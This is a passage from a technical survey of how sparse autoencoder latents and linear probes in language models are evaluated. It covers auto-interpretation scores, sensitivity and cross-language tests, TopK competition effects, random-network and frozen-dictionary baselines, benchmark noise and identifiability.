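Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the prediction of values with yes-or-no questions. For each latent, Llama-3.1-70B read 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and wrote a description. A judge then took two tests:

- **Detection.** The judge reads the description and five passages, and decides for each passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
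- **Fuzzing.** Each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether they are the right ones.

Both tests can measure false positives and misses, but a single accuracy figure combines them. An accuracy of 0.75 could mean the judge was right on 95% of inactive passages and 55% of active ones, or the reverse.

Paulo and colleagues scored each latent's description on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma-2-9B, the median accuracy was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. Shi and colleagues point out that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a good score does not prove that a latent is meaningful.

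When fuzzing and detection scores disagree, the difference can show what is wrong with the description. One latent, described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the right words when they were marked, as in "this is needed because", but the description was too vague about context for the judge to pick out the right passages.

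Another latent responded to web addresses containing query parameters. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required predicting which parts of each address would be active, and the description identified only the kind of text, not the exact tokens.

The judge model can also cause a low score. For the same descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama-3.1-70B, but similar detection and fuzzing scores. On a set of 81 descriptions, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Simulation also cost about 30 times as much as either of the others when the judge predicted values one token at a time.

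The inactive passages in these tests are often too easy. Paulo and colleagues chose them at random, and a random passage rarely contains the word that activates the latent. If a latent responds to *bank* only in its financial sense, the description "the word *bank*" will still do well, because hardly any of the inactive passages will mention a river bank. Paulo and colleagues suggest using latents with similar directions to find harder examples. For quoted speech, a good test would include song titles in quotation marks and dialogue without quotation marks.

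### Why the strongest examples flatter a description

Researchers often describe a latent from the passages where it is most active, then test the description on passages chosen the same way. Suppose a description fits every example in the top tenth of a latent's activations but only half of the rest. Its recall would be 100% when tested on the top tenth, but 55% across all activations.

Paulo and colleagues drew ten test passages from each tenth of the activation range. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better for identifying passages where the latent was inactive, but missed more of the weaker activations. For one latent, the description written from the strongest examples was "The concept of a buffer", which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description based on the full range also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored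 0.95 and 0.93. The first description fit part of the latent's behaviour, but the latent seems to respond to the letters "buff" at least as much as to the idea of protection.

Descriptions written from the strongest examples sometimes score higher than those written from the full range. For another latent, the strongest examples led to a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The full range led to a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. The test should therefore cover the full range, but the description can be written from whichever examples give the best score on that test.

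*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern in multilingual text. Median detection accuracy was 0.75, but precision tended to be higher than recall. The paper attributes this to basing the descriptions on the strongest examples, which often came from only one or a few languages.

### Writing new texts that should activate the latent

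Another approach is to have a language model write texts that fit the description and measure how often the latent is active on them. This sensitivity test detects only the description's false positives, which are texts that fit it but don't activate the latent, so it has to be paired with a test that includes texts that don't fit. If the latent doesn't activate, the description may be too broad, the latent may be unreliable, or the language model may have written texts that don't fit the description.

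Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed the description from the procedure. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They think this was because some descriptions were too general.

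One test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so one with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would have about a 15% chance of being active on five or fewer. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

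Human raters compared new texts with real examples, without knowing which were which, to check whether the writing model was at fault. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from the latents. One possible cause is absorption, as in the earlier case of a "dog" latent that stays off on labradors.

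Tian and colleagues say the problem affects many interpretable latents, but the 82 are only about 6% of those with high scores. The share could be higher or lower among the latents they left out, which were most of the dictionary. They kept 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they started with, because they needed enough examples of each latent and required at least 90% of its shortened excerpts to still activate it. This excluded rare latents and those that depend on long contexts, and a latent for quoted speech could easily be among them.

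### The same meaning in another language or script

A description such as "mice" implies that the latent responds to mice in any language the network understands. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words.

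Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in all four forms, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. The study used SAEs with 16,384 latents and took the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose descriptions concerned content rather than spelling or grammar. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they were off on another version of the same sentence:

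| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents were off about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. Karne calls this gap an upper bound, because the selection favoured latents that work in English and Russian. The selection didn't favour either Serbian script, so the difference between the two scripts, shown in the last two columns, is more reliable. Karne suggests that this difference arose because the network saw less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script during training.

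The lower rates at layer 16 may partly reflect less selective latents. The latents at that layer were also active on about 22% of unrelated sentences, compared with around 5% at layer 53. Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active only on the word for mice in the middle of a sentence would count as inactive. Differences in word order could therefore explain part of the gap between languages, but not the gap between the two scripts.

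Karne attributes the failures to the latents rather than to the models that wrote the descriptions, because descriptions by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite led to nearly the same ratio of Cyrillic to Latin failures. This argument is weak because the descriptions affect the percentages only by influencing which latents are selected, and removing that influence hardly changed the results. Two models could therefore write equally poor descriptions and still produce the same ratio.

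Karne's manual check of 60 failures is more informative. It found that 92% of the descriptions at least partly fitted the latent's strongest examples, but the described concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences on which the latent had failed. In the other 42%, the latent was active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence that its description didn't fit. In one published example, a latent described as "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

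Those cases still show that the latent behaves inconsistently across languages, but the description had already failed in English. The 58% are better evidence that a suitable description stopped working in Serbian. Karne didn't check the sentences where the latents stayed active, so we can't calculate a corrected failure rate.

### When competition switches a latent off

In a TopK SAE, a latent with a correct description can still be off where it should be active, because only the $k$ latents with the highest scores can be active. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 2.1 and 2.0, so the first two are active. If a paraphrase raises the third score to 2.2, the second latent switches off even though its own score hasn't changed.

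Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026). They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, then tested whether latents active on a text stayed active on paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Their main results concern "rare" latents, those active on 0.5–5% of inputs. As $k$ rose from 32 to 64 and then 128, the average sensitivity of these latents fell from 0.645 to 0.591 and 0.497. Width made almost no difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest SAEs to the widest. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so the problem would not show up in the FVU.

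With a larger $k$, the cutoff falls among lower scores that lie closer together. The share of inputs on which the scores just above and below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. In the widest SAE with $k = 128$, paraphrasing switched off 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6% of those farthest above it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rose with the number of active latents and fell with width. The difference may come from which activations each study tested. Tian and colleagues built their texts mainly from each latent's strongest examples, which are probably far above any cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues included every activation, however weak. Raising $k$ also adds weak activations that a smaller $k$ would have left out of both the original and the paraphrase, so the average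 can fall without any latent becoming less reliable.

Huang and colleagues didn't test any descriptions, so they can't say whether a latent that switched off should have stayed on. One of their paraphrases changed "former secretary of state" to "ex-secretary of state", and a latent for the word *former* should switch off in that case. They also averaged the activations over all tokens in each text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on individual tokens. They left about three quarters of the latents in use out of their averages because each was active on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. This would probably exclude a latent active on 1 token in 1,000.

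They also tried to fix the problem by adding a loss term during training. For each latent active on a text, the term raises that latent's score on the paraphrase above the scores of the latents just below the cutoff. On the data used to choose the method and its settings, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 12.3 percentage points. On 856 new texts, sensitivity rose by 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction was almost unchanged. The same fix gained only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and had no clear effect on Gemma-2-9B, where far fewer inputs had scores crowded around the cutoff.

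A researcher can find out why a latent switched off by comparing its scores on the original text and the paraphrase before the TopK selection. If the two scores are almost the same but other latents now score higher, the selection rule caused the latent to switch off. If its score is much lower on the paraphrase, the latent probably depends on something in the original wording, and the description needs to include it.

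## Comparison with random networks, random dictionaries and simple probes

Researchers usually compare a held-out score with guessing, which gets half the answers right on a balanced test. But a classifier can beat guessing even when it is trained on activations from a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, so the average vector of a film review depends on which words the review contains. A classifier trained on these averages can learn that *awful* goes with bad reviews and *wonderful* with good ones, so it will beat guessing on new reviews.

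A null model is a more informative comparison. It lacks the structure that the researcher claims to have found but resembles the real case in other respects. The researcher runs the same procedure on both and compares the scores. Null models differ in what they remove:

| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between the property and the activations | The trained network and its dictionary |
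| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The text, the architecture and a distinct vector for each token |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned to compute | What the network learned about individual tokens |
| Random rotation of the activations | Any special role for single neurons | Everything a linear reader can use |
| Dictionary directions frozen at random | The directions the SAE would have learned | The trained network and the rest of the SAE |

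Comparing against shuffled labels can show that a property is related to the activations, but not that training created the relationship. The random network in the film example would pass that test. A random rotation $Q$ is a good control for claims about single neurons, because it mixes each neuron with all the others. It doesn't work as a control for a linear classifier, because the rotated weights $Qw$ give the same output on the rotated activation $Qx$ as the original weights $w$ give on $x$, since $(Qw)^\top(Qx) = w^\top x$.

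### Probes on random networks

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a named property from activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing a probe's score against the scores of probes on randomised networks. The p-value is calculated as for shuffled documents, with a new random network in place of each shuffle. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

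The paper applies the test with 100 random networks to BERT, an early language model from Google. For sentiment, it uses 1,000 film-review sentences and averages the activations over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks at the 0.05 level. This means that at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, and the test may have missed a real difference because each probe had only 900 training sentences for activations with 768 entries.

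For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack this information, because many words are nearly always the same part of speech and random layers preserve their identity.

The paper's third experiment concerns a well-known claim that language models have an internal map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on the places' names. The experiment repeats this with Pythia-160M and compares it with random networks that keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers. A linear probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after random layers. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly at first, but by the last layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation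 among the random networks. This need not be a large gain in $R^2$, because such random networks can differ very little from one another.

The 0.45 weakens some claims more than others. The embeddings are a trained part of the network, so a probe that succeeds on them is evidence that the network represents location. But only the gain over random layers is evidence that the layers compute location from context.

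### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs can also produce well-described latents from untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. The first had new random weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The second kept the trained embeddings and had new random weights everywhere else. The third used the model's initial weights, saved before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, even when the same token repeated.

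The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each version, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active per token. A language model then described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The usual check, which measures how well a model predicts text after the reconstruction replaces its activations, is uninformative here because a random network predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

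Descriptions failed in the control, where tokens had no consistent vectors, so the random networks probably scored well because their latents could respond to particular tokens. A latent that is active only on *bank* is easy to describe correctly.

To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

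$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent's token entropy is 0 bits if it is active on a single token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if latents in later layers respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. But the control had high entropy at every layer because its latents couldn't respond consistently to any token. High entropy therefore suggests an abstract latent only if the latent also has a good description.

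Despite these results, trained and random networks may still contain different kinds of latents, because their average scores can be close even when some latents differ substantially. Suppose 90 of 100 latents respond to single tokens and score 0.9 in both networks, while the other ten score 0.8 in the trained network and 0.6 in the random one. The averages are 0.89 and 0.87, although the scores of the ten latents of most interest differ by 0.2. A researcher testing one posited variable should therefore compare it with similar variables from the random network, such as those with the same entropy, rather than with the average latent.

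Other evidence also limits the conclusion. In the smallest Pythia models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. According to a second-hand summary in a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers said the results were valid but partly due to how the descriptions were produced. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may be describing the random networks faithfully, since passing on the identity of tokens is a simple form of computation.

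Applying this control to a variable posited from a residual takes a lot of computation, because the researcher has to train a new dictionary on each random network, compute its residuals and search them for a variable in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several null models need no more computation than a forward pass, but that is true only if nothing needs retraining. Training one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a high-end GPU, so even 20 null dictionaries of that size would take about 240 hours.

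### Why chess gives a clearer answer

In chess, dictionaries recover much more of the board from a trained network than from a random one. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer trained on written records of games. The records list the moves but don't show the board, so the network has to infer where the pieces are. The researchers chose latents that indicated a board property, such as a knight on f3, with at least 95% precision in one set of games. They then used these latents to reconstruct the board in new games. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the board information in its activations.

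Even in chess, some scores came from the wording of the records. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction score was 0.52. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and a latent can get those squares right without following the game. When the researchers left them out, the score fell to 0.01. Probes on the random network also reached 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, because this correlates with the move number and the form of the record. Each property therefore needs its own comparison, since a random network can predict a few properties well even when it predicts most of them badly.

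The difference between chess and ordinary language probably has a lot to do with how much individual tokens reveal. The move Nf3 puts a knight on f3, but it doesn't show whether the knight is still there twenty moves later. In contrast, a few words often reveal the topic or sentiment of a text. Heap and colleagues add that useful concepts in chess may not be sparse in the way concepts in language are.

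Whether a linear probe can detect quoted speech in a random network may depend on the punctuation. If the text uses different characters for opening and closing marks, there has been one more opening mark than closing marks inside a quotation, and equal numbers outside it. An attention layer with random weights may come close to averaging the tokens so far, and a linear probe can read the difference in counts from that average. After 100 tokens, the difference is only 1/100, but it is present without any training. If the same character opens and closes quotations, the probe has to detect whether the number of marks so far is odd, which no linear function of the average can do. Text that uses the same character for both is therefore a better test of learned computation, provided that the tokenizer doesn't give opening and closing marks different tokens. Many tokenizers do, because they combine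 an opening mark with the space before it.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They had noticed that one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. This made them wonder how much the learned directions contribute to an SAE's scores.

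In February 2026, they published results for three constrained versions. The first freezes the latents' directions at random values. The second, called soft-frozen, lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or above. The third freezes the encoder's templates, so training can change only the thresholds and the directions. Everything else in each version trains as usual, on 500 million tokens.

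In the summary figures, the controls score 0.87 on descriptions, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Probing here means detecting a concept from the single latent that best separates texts with and without it. Editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

No single control achieved all of these results. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token, the averages over three seeds were:

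| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the SAE with frozen directions, which did badly on editing. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen SAE, which had a description score of 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7.

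The gaps also look small partly because the scales don't start at zero; guessing scores 0.5 on probing. At layer 19, the fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 and the best control scored 0.74, so the control's margin over guessing was about a quarter smaller. The editing score averages two rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.5, and frozen directions scored only slightly higher. At layer 19, and in Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 on editing, so the test was unlikely to separate them from the controls there.

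In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests across both models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so a difference that isn't significant could still be real. The controls are therefore more fairly described as coming close to fully trained SAEs than as matching them.

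The controls are also only partly random because, as Shi and colleagues point out, whatever isn't frozen still learns from the trained network's activations. An SAE with frozen directions can learn when to activate each one, and a description is a claim about when a latent is active. Its good scores are therefore evidence against the importance of learned directions, but not against everything the SAE learned. The random directions behind the 0.69 probing score were also drawn to vary in the same way as real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the probing score was 0.67 and the variance explained fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

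The soft-frozen SAE has more freedom still. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $r$ and training can choose it freely. In 2,304 dimensions, $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so $w$ can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out a close match, but it leaves room for a rough one. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible match to about 0.31. Single-latent probing then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the rough match can't account for all of the soft-frozen SAE's success.

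Learned directions mattered more in a test on a known circuit. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to*, which GPT-2 Small completes with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced how the model does this. They changed a limited number of latents and checked whether this had the same effect as swapping in the activation from a sentence with different names. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with frozen directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

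The circuit test may have been harder for random directions than the editing test because it allows only a few latents. The editing test trains a mask to select which latents to change. With 73,728 latents available, the mask could combine many random directions to produce the required change. The circuit test also works only for tasks that researchers already understand well, and there are few of these.

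Comparisons between dictionaries need a random baseline too. Large dictionaries have some similar directions by chance, so finding similar directions in two dictionaries trained from different seeds doesn't by itself confirm them. For a given direction in 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every similarity score next to the score for random dictionaries. In some experiments with limited training, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

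### Simple probes as rivals

A posited variable must also be compared with simpler ways to obtain the same information. In *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, dictionaries detected single concepts better than neurons, principal components and individual entries of the activation did. A linear probe, which unlike these alternatives uses labels to learn its direction, is much harder to beat.

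Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that use SAE latents with ordinary probes on the activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page and deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another. Their main results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

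The latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. They can help only by presenting that information in a more convenient form. For example, if one latent stands for the right concept, a classifier can find it from a handful of examples, whereas a probe on the full activation has to estimate thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested SAE probes in four conditions where this should matter: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in all four. They did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods gave no consistent improvement. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result from Wu and colleagues (2025), who also found SAEs uncompetitive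 at steering a model's output.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs as general-purpose detectors, but weaker evidence against any particular latent. To train a probe for quotation, someone has to think of quotation and label examples of it, while an SAE might reveal a variable nobody thought to look for. A real variable could also predict a human label poorly because the network's category differs from the human one.

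A probe can still help explain why a latent fails. Suppose a quoted-speech latent is right on 70% of tokens in a balanced test. If a probe on the same activations is right on 95%, the activations contain the information and the latent captures it badly. If the probe also gets 70%, the network may not represent quotation clearly. In the chess study, linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on the same ones.

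### Noise in the scores

The gaps between real and null models are often only a few hundredths, so it matters how much a score varies between repeated runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this by running each *SAEBench* test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, with a different random seed each time. If a score has a standard deviation of $s$ across the five runs, two single runs must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. The factor is $2.78 \times \sqrt{2}$, where 2.78 is the two-sided critical value of the t distribution for a standard deviation estimated from five runs, and $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the noise in both scores.

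| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Description accuracy | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries, but by this standard the 0.03 gap between frozen and trained directions on single-latent probing would be too small to detect from one run of each. The version with 113 datasets, which Chanin bases on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, could detect a gap almost a tenth as large.

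Rerunning a test on the same dictionary doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The editing score had a standard deviation of 0.001 in Chanin's repeated runs, but 0.049 across the three seeds of the fully trained SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested. A researcher who compares one trained dictionary with one control could easily mistake variation between training runs for a real difference.

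Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including single-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best for each seed.

A repeatable score can also measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, again with 4,096 latents each. He added an untrained "oracle" whose latents had the exact directions of the first 4,096 features and always took the correct values, so a valid test should rank it first.

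It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. This test starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male, because they always occurred together in its training data. The test then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears. When it switched off 500 latents instead of the standard 10, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

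Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off latents harms the probe for one class more than the probes for similar classes. At its standard setting, its score had almost no correlation with the match to the true features. When the test switched off 500 latents in real language models, the score also fell as training went on. Shi and colleagues report that the score can be higher for a random network than for a trained one. This is partly because it is measured relative to the network's own probes, which start out much weaker in a random network. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

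Probing did better, as its scores had rank correlations of up to 0.87 with how closely the SAEs matched the true features, but the scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected the single features it was expected to contain with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check description and editing scores in the same way, because descriptions need real text and editing needs a real language model.

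## When several sets of variables fit equally well

When two sets of variables predict the same distribution of activations, testing them on new texts can't show which is right, however many texts a researcher collects. A set of variables is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions rule out every other set, except those that differ only in the order, sign or scale of the variables. For example, doubling a variable's values and halving its direction vector leaves the predicted activations unchanged.

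### Rotating the variables

Suppose two coordinates of an activation depend on how formal a text is, $z_1$, and how technical it is, $z_2$. The variables are independent, and each has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Their directions are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 0.

Now rotate the variables by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

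If we give the new variables the directions (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), they produce the same activations. A text with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ has the activation (2, 1). Its new values are 1.41 and 0, and 1.41 × (1.41, 0.71) is again (2, 1). The same works for any rotation $Q$ and any matrix of directions $W$:

$$x = Wz = (WQ^\top)(Qz), \qquad (WQ^\top)(WQ^\top)^\top = WW^\top$$

The new variables also have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If they jointly follow a bell curve, being uncorrelated makes them independent, so they satisfy every assumption the old ones did. One researcher could report "formality" and "technicality", another could report "formal and technical" and "technical but informal", and no sample of activations could show which pair the network uses. Both researchers would have correctly identified the plane in which the activations vary. This problem doesn't arise with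 a single variable, because its direction can only change sign.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Rotation becomes detectable when the values don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the variables are quoted speech and computer code, each present on a tenth of inputs, independently, with the same two directions as before:

| Text | Original values | Rotated values |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
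| Quotation only | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Code only | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

The rotated variables are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, since the second is always 0 when the first is 1.41. Independent component analysis chooses its axes by assuming independence, which rules out the rotated variables. Requiring non-negative values also rules them out, because one of them can be −0.71. So does preferring the sparser description, since an average of 0.20 original variables are nonzero per input, compared with 0.37 rotated ones.

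Each assumption can also lead to the wrong answer if it is false. Suppose quotation and code usually occur together: both appear on 8% of inputs, and each appears alone on another 2%. The original variables still average 0.20 nonzero values per input, but the rotated ones now average 0.16. A researcher who allowed negative values and preferred sparsity would choose the rotated pair.

When variables outnumber dimensions, their values can be ambiguous even if every direction is known. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third variable alone or from the first two together. If at most $k$ variables are active at once, avoiding this ambiguity requires every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, which is called the spark condition. Otherwise, some combination of $2k$ directions would add up to zero, and moving half of its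 terms to the other side would give two different descriptions of one activation. The spark condition requires at least $2k$ dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and perhaps a few hundred active features per token, so it has enough.

To identify the directions as well, the data must be varied enough. If two variables always occurred together at the same strength, it would be impossible to tell them apart using activations alone.

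### Known directions that dictionaries miss

Dictionaries can fail to find the right variables even when the data should be sufficient. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, the 3,200 directions were random, so practically any 100 of them are linearly independent in the 100-dimensional space. This satisfies the spark condition for up to 50 active features. On average, only 20 were active at a time, each with a positive strength of around 1.

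When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered the features almost perfectly, which confirms that the information was there, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs missed almost all of it. In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 6%, and even TopK missed more than half of the directions. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance. The rarest features contribute less than a millionth of the variance, so ignoring them barely reduces how much a dictionary explains.

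The data contain no noise, so the true directions with the true values would explain 100% of the variance. The SAEs therefore did not find the best solution, whereas solutions that differ only by a rotation tie exactly. This may be partly because the encoder compares the activation with each template only once. If the templates were the true directions, interference would give about 40 absent features a higher score than a typical active one. The correct dictionary would then reconstruct the activation badly, and a wrong one could do as well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

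The features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data occur independently, whereas real features are correlated and form hierarchies. They acknowledge this, but argue that realistic data would only be harder. They also tried the correlated features of *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64. With 100 active latents, BatchTopK explained 89%, but its average cosine was 0.49. So even with correlated features, good reconstruction didn't mean that the latents closely matched the true features. TopK's advantage may be specific to artificial data, because on Gemma-2-2B its partly random versions came about as close to the fully trained SAE as the partly random versions of other designs did.

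### Two seeds, two dictionaries

A researcher can check whether the directions found in a trained network depend on chance, even though nobody knows the true ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, at one MLP of Pythia-160M. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoders' templates and once using the decoders' directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

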